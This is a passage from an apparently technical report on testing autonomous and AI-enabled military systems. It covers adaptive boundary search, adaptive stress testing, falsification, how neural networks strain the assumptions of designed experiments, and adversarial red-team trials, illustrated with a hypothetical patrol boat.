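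Random failures far from any boundary cause more trouble. If the boat fails once in a hundred easy encounters because of a rare sensor fault, that failure makes the surrounding results look varied, and the search places more runs there. Mullins's search performed much worse as the rate of such errors rose from 0 to 10 percent, though it still performed better than the space-filling design. Repeating a suspicious run several times would show whether its result was typical, but would leave fewer runs for other scenarios.

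A pass/fail score can also miss an important change. In another simulation, Mullins ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with random currents and errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position. In one scenario, the vehicle sometimes continued its mission and sometimes turned for home early because it calculated that the tide would use up its fuel. The mission score varied less there than in many other scenarios, so a search based on that score would have missed that scenario, but the vehicle's closest distance to the survey area varied sharply. Mullins therefore wrote a program that finds boundaries in 66 separate measurements. It takes roughly 20 seconds to process about 860,000 runs, compared with two hours for the earlier method.

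Choosing which scenarios to run live takes further judgment. For a planned test of a small underwater vehicle, RAPT produced about 123,000 completed simulations. In most of its boundary pairs, the vehicle's path differed only slightly between the two runs, so that it clipped the edge of a no-go area in one and just cleared it in the other. Mullins chose five pairs in which the vehicle behaved in different ways, such as abandoning a waypoint that was too close to a no-go area or transmitting its data before surveying. Picking the pairs with the smallest gaps would have filled the test with near copies of the same event.

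The team then simulated about 2,000 slight variations of each chosen scenario. Most of the scenarios were much closer to a boundary than estimated from the original runs. In one pair, the estimated distance fell from 0.34 to about 0.05. Three of the five pairs also had other boundaries nearby that the first search had missed. For example, a small difference in fuel determined whether the vehicle resumed its survey after transmitting. The best pairs for a live test are therefore close enough to reveal what causes a change but far enough apart that ordinary variations in current or speed will not put both runs on the same side of the boundary.

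### Looking for the likeliest failure

RAPT gives no extra weight to conditions that occur often. Many other search methods look only for failures, and some look for the most likely failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure (*falsification*), finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur.

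Probability matters because testers can almost always make a system fail if the simulation lets them do anything. A ferry that swerves into the patrol boat at the last second will hit it however good the software is. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the sequence of events with the highest probability among those that end in failure. If xₜ is what happens in the surroundings at step t, such as a gust or a turn by another vessel, and sₜ is the situation at that moment, the method maximizes

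p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ),

subject to the sequence ending in a failure.

Suppose the patrol boat comes too close to another vessel in two simulated encounters. In one, the other vessel makes a sharp turn, which has a probability of 0.01. In the second, the radar misses the vessel on three sweeps in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, or 0.001 in all. If everything else about the encounters is equally probable, the encounter with the sharp turn is ten times as likely, and the developers should probably look at it first.

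The search uses reinforcement learning. The program chooses the disturbances and receives the logarithm of each one's probability as a reward, so adding up the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure and a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not. The penalty matters early in the search because it ranks safe runs by how close they came to failure. A safe pass at 210 meters receives a smaller penalty than one at 400 meters.

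Lee and colleagues used the method on ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system in the planted-bug experiment, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. The prototypes were compiled programs with hidden internal state, so the search could not set the aircraft's positions directly. Instead, it chose the seeds that fixed the simulator's random draws at each step. The same sequence of seeds always recreates the same encounter, so the search could return to any earlier moment and try different seeds from there.

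It organizes these attempts as a branching tree. At each branch point, it usually picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward that has followed that seed, n is how often the program has tried it, N is how often it has visited the branch point, and c sets how adventurous the search is. A seed with few tries gets a larger bonus, so a single unlucky result does not rule it out. From time to time the program adds a new seed, and it completes each new branch with random choices.

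A failure in these tests was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The team searched encounters involving two or three aircraft and reported its findings to the developers, who could use them to improve the software and assess the remaining risk. It also ran ACAS X and the older system side by side, a form of differential testing, to search for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. ACAS X later became the international standard.

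The answer depends on the probabilities that testers give the simulator. Records of air traffic or shipping can supply reasonable figures for peacetime, but an enemy has good reason to create encounters that are very unlikely by those figures. The method is also poor at finding several different faults, because once it reaches a failure, it searches for more probable versions of that failure, whereas RAPT keeps exploring areas with few runs.

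### Evolution and planning

Falsification tools often guide a search by *robustness*, which measures how far a run is from breaking a rule. If the patrol boat must stay 200 meters away, a pass at 260 meters has a robustness of 60 and a pass at 90 has a robustness of −110. A genetic algorithm keeps the scenarios with the lowest robustness, combines parts of them, makes small random changes and tests the new scenarios. Bayesian optimization fits a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, and uses it to choose the next run.

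Robustness is a good guide when the boat's clearance shrinks gradually toward 200 meters. It helps little if the boat always passes at 300 meters on one side of a boundary and 90 on the other, because every safe run then has the same clearance. Mullins avoided such measures partly because designing them requires detailed knowledge of the mission.

In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, a 2026 paper that the Office of Naval Research helped fund, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues search for failures with a method adapted from robot path planning. Their program starts with one arrangement of obstacles and builds a tree of slightly altered arrangements, often extending it from those that came closest to causing a failure. If the program moves an obstacle that the vehicle sees only partway through a run, it reuses the run up to that point and simulates only the rest.

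They tested it on a simulated car with a neural-network controller that had learned to drive along a winding track. Each search moved three round obstacles until the car crashed. The average number of arrangements tested before the first crash, over 20 attempts, was:

| Search | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 84 | 182 | 240 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 193 | 211 |
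| Bayesian optimization | 59 | 123 | 156 |
| Simplified planning | 57 | 96 | 110 |

The genetic algorithm did worse than random placement on the two shorter tracks. On the long track, planning needed less than half as many tests as random placement, and only 34 percent as much simulation because it reused parts of earlier runs. But the car was fairly easy to crash. Even on the long track, about one in 240 random arrangements caused a crash. The comparison does not show how the methods would rank if failures were a thousand times rarer, which is closer to what testers of a mature system face.

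*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents GENBO, a tool that uses mutation to find boundaries. GENBO starts with a pair of similar situations on a track where the car drives successfully. It changes the car's position, speed and direction step by step until the car fails, then tests the middle of the sequence and keeps halving it until one member of a pair succeeds and the other fails. Halving can find the change in a sequence of 1,000 steps in about ten tests. Biagiola and Tonella then retrained two driving models with examples from these boundaries. On separate tracks, the retrained models succeeded up to three times as often on average. A navy could also use its boundary scenarios for training, but it would need fresh ones for the test.

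### Failures that exist only in the simulator

An adaptive search for failures will also find mistakes in the simulation. If a programming error makes the simulated radar lose any vessel that crosses due north, a space-filling design will put only a few runs near that bearing. An adaptive search will detect the abrupt change in results and add hundreds more, and testers may get a long list of failures that could never happen at sea.

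Some false failures come from impossible scenarios. Random settings can place an obstacle on top of the underwater vehicle's recovery point, so that no software could complete the mission. Mullins removed such runs from the results. GENBO prevents impossible scenarios by limiting the car's starting speed, distance from the center of the lane and angle to the road. Without these limits, the search could start the car sideways at full speed and record a failure that isn't evidence of bad driving.

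Some scenarios are possible but unfair, so Biagiola and Tonella use only failures that an expert driver, or an autopilot with full knowledge of the track, could have avoided. For the patrol boat, testers could ask an experienced skipper to steer through the same simulated encounter. If the skipper also collides, the failure may be due more to the scenario than to the software, though it may still help a commander decide when to keep the boat in port.

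Testers can also rerun a failure in a second simulator built by a different team. If the failure disappears, one of the two simulators is probably wrong, but this does not show which. Mullins points out that connecting the vehicle's software to two simulators would double the cost of that work. Even a simulator with no programming errors can put a boundary in the wrong place if its data are inaccurate. This happened when RAPT's scenarios were run at sea and the real currents bore almost no relation to those in the tide files.

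### Why a search gives no failure rate

An adaptive search deliberately favors difficult conditions, so the share of its runs that fail is not an estimate of how often a system will fail in service. Suppose 5 percent of the patrol boat's real encounters fall near a boundary, where it fails half of the time, and it fails in 1 percent of the others. Its true failure rate is then 3.45 percent. If the search puts 60 percent of its runs near the boundary, about 30 percent of all its runs will fail, almost nine times the true rate.

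Analysts can correct for this if they know how often each condition occurs in service and how likely the search was to choose it. They weight each run by the first probability divided by the second. In the example, runs near the boundary get a weight of 0.05/0.6, or 0.083, and the others get 0.95/0.4, or 2.375. The weighted failure rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.083 + 0.4 × 0.01 × 2.375, which again comes to 3.45 percent. This weighting is known as *importance sampling*. Corso and colleagues describe a family of methods based on it that produce many more failures than ordinary random runs and then convert the results into a failure rate.

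This correction is hard to apply to RAPT's results. RAPT picks the highest-scoring proposals after each batch, so the chance that it would have chosen a particular scenario depends on all earlier results and has no simple formula. Testers also rarely know how often a military system will meet each condition. They could run a separate random sample under several assumptions about the mission and report a rate for each.

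An adaptive search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. As with live tests, 3,000 random runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000, if the simulation is accurate. An adaptive search of the same size doesn't establish that limit, because most of its runs may have fallen along a harmless boundary, such as the one between two safe ways of passing a barge, and left a dangerous corner of the factor space almost untested. Lee and colleagues note that falsification generally cannot prove that failures are absent. Formal verification can prove this by checking every possible state of a mathematical model, but the model usually has to be much simpler than one of a boat with cameras in a crowded harbor.

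If a search finds no faults, testers can check whether the method is able to find them. They could plant several known faults in a copy of the boat's software, such as one that makes the camera misjudge distance at a visibility of 400 meters, and run the same search with the same budget. If the search misses most of the planted faults, its failure to find faults in the real software is weak evidence of safety.

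## Evidence on whether neural networks break the assumptions of test design

A neural network converts an input, such as a camera image, into an output using millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes a rule for telling a kayak from a wave, so testers cannot look the rule up in the code. They have to infer how the network will behave from the cases they try, and the methods for choosing those cases rest on five assumptions:

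| Assumption | Where testers rely on it |
|---|---|
| Performance changes smoothly between tested points | Two-level experiments, surrogate models |
| A few factors and simple interactions explain most of the variation | Fractional factorials, low-strength covering arrays, screening |
| Testers can name and set the important factors | All four methods |
| The system stays the same during and after the test | All four methods |
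| Errors are independent and vary equally everywhere | Power calculations, error bars |

The Pentagon's research and engineering office doubts several of these assumptions. The Department of Defense web page *Developmental Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence* warns that machine learning has no theory to support interpolation and calls fixed configurations "a thing of the past." The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that a vision network may have hundreds of millions of weights without any simple meaning. In an ordinary regression, a coefficient might be the meters of clearance lost to fog. If these objections are entirely right, the navy can learn from a 16-run factorial only how one version of the patrol boat behaved in 16 encounters.

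### Smooth change between tested points

Two-level experiments, surrogates and covering arrays can all miss an abrupt change between tested values. Adaptive search looks for such changes, but it needs early runs in which the response shows some change. *Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators* (2025) describes a simulator whose response bends sharply at one point. If the first simulations miss the bend, the surrogate predicts a straight line across that point.

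An image classifier scores each category and reports the one with the highest score. If "kayak" scores 0.51 and "wave" 0.49, a slight change in the image can reverse the answer. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested vision networks on images shifted by whole pixels and by sixths of a pixel, and compared their worst-case accuracy. A network redesigned to respond consistently to shifts did better than the standard ones, so some of this sensitivity comes from the network's design, and engineers can reduce it.

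Sensitivity to small changes can also arise late in the processing. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) examined models that answer questions about pictures. The vision component's internal description of an image changed little when researchers rotated the image by up to 30 degrees. But when asked whether one picture could be a rotated copy of another, the models often failed to recognize true copies. Commercial models did better than open ones but had the same weakness. A tester who saw only the internal descriptions would have expected better answers.

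### What averaging does to the jumps

Defenders of designed experiments can reply that testers rarely care about a single output. An encounter at sea involves thousands of images, and a test averages over many encounters. Suppose the boat's camera detects a kayak only when visibility exceeds a threshold that depends on the light, the waves and the kayak. Across encounters, the threshold varies around 800 meters with a standard deviation of 200. Detection in any one encounter changes abruptly at the threshold, but the share of encounters with a detection rises smoothly with visibility, from 16 percent at 600 meters to 50 percent at 800 and 84 percent at 1,000.

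Averaging smooths the curve only because the thresholds differ widely. If they had a standard deviation of 10 meters, the share would rise from almost zero at 770 meters to almost 100 percent at 830, and testers with runs only at 600 and 1,000 meters would not see where or how sharply it rose. The choice of response variable also matters. The closest distance in an encounter depends on its worst moment, so a few seconds of missed detections can determine it.

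In the earlier experiment with rotated digits, each answer is either right or wrong, but a straight line between the average accuracies on covered images at 15 and 45 degrees predicts 73 percent at 30 degrees, close to the actual 76. Extrapolating from the 99 percent accuracy on upright digits and the 96 percent at 15 degrees gives 93 percent at 30 degrees, which is much too high.

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the reply on a real robot in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. They trained a general-purpose neural network to control a robot arm in three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block in. They varied the object's position on an 11 by 11 grid, the height of the table (three levels) and the position of a camera (three levels). They ran every combination the arm could reach,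 2,331 in all, and scored how far the robot got through each task.

Surrogates fitted to only 100 trials of a task accurately predicted the average scores, even for table areas, a table height and a camera position absent from the training demonstrations. Errors at individual settings leveled off above zero, which the researchers attribute partly to imperfect surrogates and perhaps to inconsistent scoring or randomness in the robot. These results are good evidence that a learned system's task performance can be regular enough to model. But the new camera position was only about 2.5 feet from those used in training, and the new table height was within an inch of those used in training.

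Other learned systems fail abruptly at the level of the whole task. *WasserMan* (2026) tested learned control policies for underwater robots, including one that opens a hatch. Moving the hatch in either direction along one axis made the learned policy fail every time, while a reference "expert" still succeeded every time. The task was therefore still possible, and the abrupt change came from the policy. Averaging over more attempts would not have helped, because they all failed.

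Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, reports an even larger drop. A robot-control network succeeded in 97.65 percent of trials in the simulator that matched its training data, but in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another simulator. A conventionally programmed controller completed all 68. Because the scenarios changed along with the simulator, the result does not isolate the effect of simulated physics or graphics. It does show that a high success rate in one setting can be a poor predictor of success in another.

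Statisticians have built surrogate models that allow for jumps in the response. *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (2025) deals with responses with two levels separated by a boundary, and *Mind the Jumps* (2025) extends the idea to problems with more inputs. Both methods need runs near the jump, so they help most after an adaptive search has found it.

### Few factors and simple interactions

Testers use half fractions and low-strength covering arrays to save runs because they expect complicated interactions to be rare or small. That expectation is less justified for a neural network, because every pixel is an input and training can make the output depend on any combination of pixels. The output can therefore depend on a combination of conditions, such as low sun, a white hull and spray on the lens.

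The robot-arm results nevertheless fit the usual assumption. Liao and colleagues found that the effects of changing several factors roughly added up. If a new camera position lowered performance by one point and a new table height lowered it by half a point, changing both would lower it by about 1.5. Object position had the largest effect, then camera position, then table height. The experiment held everything else constant, including the lighting, so it cannot show whether three factors are enough. The ranking also depends on how much the researchers changed each factor.

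Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, applied a factorial design to training itself. They adapted a speech-recognition model nine times, combining three degrees of audio compression with three random seeds. In training, the seed controls such things as the order in which the model receives its examples. The response was the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups of speakers, divided by the overall error rate. The two factors explained these shares of its variation:

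| Groups compared | Compression | Seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 8% | 85% | 6% |
| Accent | 1% | 91% | 8% |
| Gender | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| Age | 91% | 5% | 4% |

Each combination had only one run, so the remainder includes both the interaction and noise. It is small in all four rows, though it reached about a quarter in two other comparisons that used a different measure of the gap. Simple effects therefore dominated here as well. But the leading factor changed completely from one response to another, so a screening experiment on one response could easily discard the factor that matters most for another.

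### Naming and setting the factors

All four methods start from a list of conditions. For a learned system, that list can omit a condition no sailor would think of, such as a camera setting. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) describes an experiment that tested four object detectors while varying the light, the camera's shutter speed and its gain (how much it amplifies the signal). All three strongly affected performance, and settings that worked well in one light did not carry over easily to another. Two of the detectors used neural networks and two used older methods, so this weakness is not unique to learned systems.

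The obvious factors sometimes explain little about why a system fails. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) tested a learned policy on 1,000 different objects and recorded a success rate of 94.1 percent. The objects' measured properties did not correlate strongly with success, although smaller objects were slightly more likely to slip. A designed experiment on those properties would probably have accounted for few of the 59 failures. But correlation mainly detects straight-line relationships, so the properties could still matter in certain combinations.

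Software may be able to find good factors when testers cannot name them. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a report on university research for the Pentagon's testing office, recommends learning factors from the inputs. Map position in the digit experiment was one such factor. Testers can calculate a learned factor for any recorded image, but they cannot stage a live encounter at a chosen point on the map. In live tests they can therefore only record the factor, as they would natural fog.

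### A system that changes when developers retrain it

Test results describe the version that testers ran, so they can go out of date if a system keeps learning. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), explains that most current models do not learn in the field, contrary to some accounts of AI. Developers train and test them, then deploy them with fixed weights. A fleet of patrol boats running identical copies of such a network is in this respect no less stable than a fleet running ordinary software.

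The difficulty begins when developers retrain the network. Ginjala and colleagues adapted the same speech model six times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new recordings of the kind used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The version with the lowest error rate on the first set had the highest on the second, so the usual check before release would have led developers to choose the wrong one.

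This variation is much wider than normal error bars. For the group with the most errors, the six versions spanned 4.68 points, while the 95 percent interval for one version was 1.76 points wide. More training data from a wider range of recordings reduced the effect but did not remove it. Three seeds of a larger version of the model showed the same pattern, differing by 0.06 points on familiar speech and 2.66 on unfamiliar speech.

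Retraining changes some responses much more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a language model three times to reason in Greek, again changing only the seed. Accuracy varied more between these runs than with any deliberate change to the data or training method, and five conclusions the researchers had already written down proved unsupported. Yet all three versions always reasoned in Greek, and their average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

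Formal guarantees can vary much more than accuracy when a network is retrained with a different random seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no sufficiently small change will alter the network's answer. Over ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points, and the best and worst versions were 83 points apart. An earlier study of 50 seeds for a different image network found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in ordinary accuracy.

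For test planners, retraining resembles the change from one day to another in a split-plot design. Testing one version in more encounters reduces the uncertainty about that version but not about the next. Suppose the boat's average clearance in fog varies between retrained versions with a standard deviation of 40 meters. Even if testers know the old version's average exactly, the new one could differ by 1.96 × √2 × 40, or 111 meters. Ginjala and colleagues use the same multiplier (2.77 standard deviations) for the smallest difference between two single-run systems that exceeds seed variation. A contractor whose new training method gains 60 meters in one attempt may therefore just have had a lucky seed.

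### Independent errors with a stable spread

A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for exactly the same input. The National Academies attribute randomness in operation mainly to the data, such as sensor noise and missing signals, and describe the resulting failures as brittle and poorly understood in theory. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, attribute more of it to the models and warn that their outputs are "rarely repeatable." Repeatability varies between systems, and Liao and colleagues ran each setting only once because their robot arm had behaved so consistently in repeated trials.

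The assumption that errors are independent is a bigger problem than the assumption that they are random. Suppose the patrol boat's camera misses kayaks in 10 percent of images. If the misses were independent, ten misses in a row would happen once in 10 billion sequences of ten images. If the network instead fails on every image of a white kayak, and one kayak in ten is white, ten misses in a row happen in 10 percent of encounters. A thousand images of one kayak are then closer to one observation than to a thousand, so testers should calculate error bars from encounters rather than images.

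Adding a second network may protect less than it appears to. If two networks each failed once in 1,000 cases and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA warned that shared causes of failure invalidate this calculation and that nobody knows how to analyze them. The engineers suggested pairing a network with rule-based software, whose failures are more likely to have different causes.

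The spread of results can also differ between conditions. Suppose the boat's distances have a standard deviation of 20 meters in clear air and 100 meters in fog, and testers make four runs with navigation working and four with it jammed in each condition. The estimated effect of jamming then has a standard error of 14 meters in clear air and 71 meters in fog. Analysts who pool the variance from all 16 runs would report 51 meters for both, making the fog result look more precise than it is and the clear-air result less precise. This also happens with conventional equipment, but a network's results may become erratic in conditions that testers do not anticipate.

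Testers also cannot use a network's own confidence in place of error bars. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* cites an Air Force general's account of an experimental targeting algorithm that was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. The outlet attributed this to inadequate training data.

### New factors for learned components

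One adaptation replaces descriptions of the world with measurements of the image. Instead of "mist", testers might use measured loss of contrast, which varies continuously and also applies to spray and smoke. Bergstrom and Messinger (2024), in *Image quality and object detection performance*, studied resolution, blur and noise as factors, and noted that images that look good to people are not necessarily good for a detector. Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Matters*, proposed a procedure for measuring how data compression and simulated sensor data affect a network, which could help testers decide whether to trust results from a simulated sea. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) looks for the intensity of bad weather at which detection becomes unreliable, so that operators know when to restrict a vehicle.

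The component's response can also be continuous. In a worked example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers use a 16-combination factorial to find what affects the distance at which a car's sensor channel detects an object.

Training choices can also be factors, as in the speech experiment. *Do-AIQ* (2022) varied the number of wrong labels, the balance between categories and the algorithm's settings in one space-filling design, then fitted a Gaussian process to the results. *Bayesian Data Augmentation and Training for Perception DNN in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2024) used a mission result, choosing training settings by how often a simulated drone landed successfully in different weather and light. With the best models, the drone landed successfully more than 70 percent of the time in every condition. But each rate came from only ten starting positions,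 and seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35 to 93 percent.

Another proposed factor is the distance between a test input and the training data. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) used a robot network's internal description of each scene, in one case a list of 512 numbers, to detect unfamiliar conditions and predict how badly the robot would perform in them. The researchers compared the predictions with more than 500 real trials covering 12 environmental factors. Each of two policies had about 20 trials per factor, enough to confirm large drops in performance but not small ones. DataEval, a software tool for test engineers, can compare new images with training images in a similar way.

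Distance calls for caution for two reasons. First, the rotated pictures show that a network's internal description can change very little while its answer goes wrong. Second, distance ties the test to the developer's data. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that tests built on training data lose their independence and cannot reveal biases in that data. If every smuggler's boat in the contractor's images is wrongly labelled as a fishing boat, a new picture of a smuggler's boat will be close to the training data and still get the wrong label. Testers can use distance to pick additional runs, but they also need a separate set of runs drawn from the mission.

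### Repeating runs and reusing earlier results

Testers can also use early results to choose later tests. Liao and colleagues started with 30 random settings, fitted a surrogate model to the results, and then chose each new setting by how much it would reduce the surrogate's uncertainty. This method usually needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the accuracy that random testing reached within 100 trials. They simulated the procedure by drawing from trials they had already completed. They also called random testing a strong baseline, so a test program that cannot change settings quickly loses little by using it.

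*Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) ran each robot experiment three times because, in early trials, three repeats often gave more information for the effort. Repeats save setup time and measure how much results vary by chance, but they use up runs that could have tested new settings. For sea trials, a few repeats in the conditions where the outcome is least certain would be a sensible compromise.

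Bayesian methods can carry evidence from one stage of testing to the next. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes Bayesian work on combining contractor, developmental and operational tests. Suppose the previous version of the patrol boat kept its distance in 45 of 50 encounters and the new one does so in 12 of 16. If analysts count each old run as one-fifth of a new run, they add 9 successes and 1 failure to the new results and estimate a success rate of 21 out of 26, or 81 percent. Giving the old runs full weight would produce 86 percent, and ignoring them 75 percent. The estimate depends heavily on a weight that someone must justify, and the seed experiments suggest that old results deserve little weight in unfamiliar conditions.

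### Partial retesting after an update

Repeating the whole operational test for each new set of weights is impractical. The National Academies' committee agreed with the Pentagon's testing office that any substantive update to a mission-critical or safety-critical AI capability needs an operational test before troops receive it, but suggested that a smaller test, perhaps in a digital twin, could be enough. The committee expected the amount of testing to depend on the scope of the changes, with later versions usually needing less.

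The scope of a change to a neural network is an unreliable guide to how much retesting it needs. Changing the seed is about the smallest change a developer can make to training, and it moved the speech model's error rate by up to 8.57 points. The difference in behavior between the two versions is a better guide. Testers could use differential testing, running both versions through a large set of simulated encounters, and then repeat at sea the encounters that had different outcomes. Because both versions face identical simulated encounters, differences in waves and traffic don't affect the comparison.

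The soft-robot study shows how a higher overall success rate can hide new failures. On one set of 1,000 objects, its learned policy succeeded with 19 that a preset motion had let slip or tip, but failed with 9 that the preset motion had handled. Replacing the preset motion with the learned policy would therefore produce a net gain of 10 objects. A retest on 100 of the objects, chosen at random, would have about a 40 percent chance of including none of the 9 new failures. If a commander had learned to trust the old version in those 9 cases, the higher average would do little to make up for the failures.

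### The 2023 Air Force study and what followed

The National Academies' committee concluded in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and maintaining AI. Existing tools mostly measured the accuracy of vision and language models in isolation and did not yet cover whole systems. An official from the testing office told the committee that the office's "tried-and-true" test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no equally proven replacements. The committee called for new designs that keep the core principles of systems engineering, and for a senior Air Force official with authority over AI testing.

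At that time the testing office had not published formal department-wide guidance on AI. In October 2023, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) still listed defining an adequate AI test among the office's research priorities. The manual of December 2024 provided the missing formal guidance for operational testing but excluded reinforcement learning. The developmental testers issued their AI guidebook in February 2025. That June, Jordan and Sparrow announced plans for a second edition that would cover reinforcement learning and generative AI. According to the research and engineering office's web page, formally approved policy for developmental testing of AI is not yet available.

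### Which assumptions fail, and for which responses

The evidence supports different answers for a single network output and for a mission result averaged over many encounters:

| Assumption | Single output | Average mission result |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth change | Often fails | Can hold close to varied training data; can fail abruptly elsewhere |
| Few factors, simple interactions | Little direct evidence | Held for three factors on a robot arm |
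| Factors that testers can name and set | Often fails | Holds in part; some failures have no obvious factor |
| Unchanging system | Holds while the weights are fixed | Same, but retraining can change results in unfamiliar conditions |
| Independent errors, stable spread | Fails for successive images of one scene | More plausible for separate encounters; testers must check the spread |

The Pentagon's objection is therefore strongest against certifying a vision network from scattered images. It is weaker against a designed experiment that measures closest distance for one fixed version of the boat, although the best evidence supporting such an experiment comes from a tabletop robot arm. A program could test the assumptions on its own system at low cost by holding back a fifth of its simulated encounters, predicting their results from the rest, and repeating this with two or three retrained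 versions.

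## Trials against opponents that adapt

All the methods so far assume that test conditions do not react to the system. That is true of weather, but an enemy crew that has watched the patrol boat for a week and noticed that its cameras work badly in fog can wait for fog and bring a jammer. In the earlier made-up figures, the boat passed at 90 meters in fog with jamming and at about 298 meters on average. The 90-meter pass may be rare if only weather and chance interference produce that combination, but an enemy could make it happen in most encounters.

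### Average performance and the worst case

Let d(b, t) be the boat's closest distance to a hostile vessel when the boat uses behavior b and the enemy uses tactic t. In a designed experiment, testers choose the tactics and estimate an average,

Σ wₜ d(b, t),

where wₜ is the weight they give to each tactic. An enemy who wants to get close looks for the tactic that gives the minimum,

minₜ d(b, t).

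Suppose the developers are choosing among three ways for the boat to react when a hostile vessel approaches, and the enemy has three tactics. The closest distances, again made up, are:

| Boat's behavior | Jamming | Decoy boat | Boat hidden to the right | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn right | 420 m | 390 m | 60 m | 290 m | 60 m |
| Turn away from the nearest vessel | 360 m | 120 m | 330 m | 270 m | 120 m |
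| Slow down | 300 m | 240 m | 180 m | 240 m | 180 m |

Turning right gives the highest average distance but also the lowest minimum. All three behaviors average more than the 200 meters the navy wants, but each can fall short of it.

Changing the weights does not solve the problem, because the enemy controls how often it hides a boat to the right. If jamming and decoys are equally common, turning right has a better average than slowing down unless the enemy hides a boat there in more than 53 percent of encounters. Testers might reasonably expect a much lower rate, but the enemy can raise it to 100 percent after seeing the boat under test turn right a few times.

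The boat could also choose its maneuver at random. If it turned right in 39 percent of encounters and away from the nearest vessel in the rest, it would average at least 225 meters against any of the three tactics, compared with the 180 meters that slowing down guarantees. But a hidden boat would still get within 60 meters in 39 percent of encounters, so randomizing helps only if the average is what matters. Randomizing also makes test results vary more, so testers need more runs.

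Chance makes the minimum harder to estimate than the average. Suppose testers try 20 tactics four times each, all 20 are equally effective, and single runs have a standard deviation of 60 meters. The lowest of the 20 averages will typically be about 56 meters below the true value. Testers who find a tactic that seems to work should therefore repeat it in new runs before reporting how well it works.

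### Scripts, red teams and trained opponents

The simplest way to include an enemy in a test is to make the threat a factor. For example, a hostile boat might approach from ahead or from the side, at 15 or 30 knots, with its jammer on or off. Testers can repeat each run and calculate statistical power as they would for any other factor, but the results cover only the tactics the planners thought of.

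In free play, a red team acting as the enemy can notice that a patrol boat always turns right and set a trap. However, the team may manage only a few runs a day, no two runs are alike, and the team improves during the test. A poor result on Friday could therefore be due to a serious weakness in the boat or to the red team's four days of practice.

Testers can also train software to play the enemy. The program might run through many thousands of simulated encounters against a fixed copy of the boat's software and receive a reward whenever it gets within 200 meters of the boat. It can try far more tactics than a human crew, and testers can save it and run it again. But like an adaptive search, it can exploit errors in the simulation, so testers need to try its best tactics at sea.

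In the "Adversarial Testing" section of its 2025 guidebook (section 5.3.5, printed page 133), DoD recommends using simulated enemy forces and adversary AI to find a system's weak points, then analyzing what each weakness would mean for the mission. It also advises testers to repeat the attacks routinely, vary them as they learn more about the system, and check whether several layers of defense hold up against different kinds of attack. DoD expects the results to help mission planners by revealing likely enemy tactics.

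The section lists three drawbacks. Assumptions about the enemy may not match real threats, the equipment and staff cost money, and repeated attacks wear out the systems under test, so a program may need spares. DoD does not specify how skilled the simulated enemy should be, how long it should have to prepare, or how much testing is enough. The only resource the section recommends is a 2018 paper on generating tests for autonomous vehicles in simulation, which is of limited help to someone planning a trial with human crews.

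### Getting comparable results from free play

Testers can ease the conflict between repeatability and realism by fixing the conditions of each run and letting the opponents act freely, as the Army did in its Apache test.

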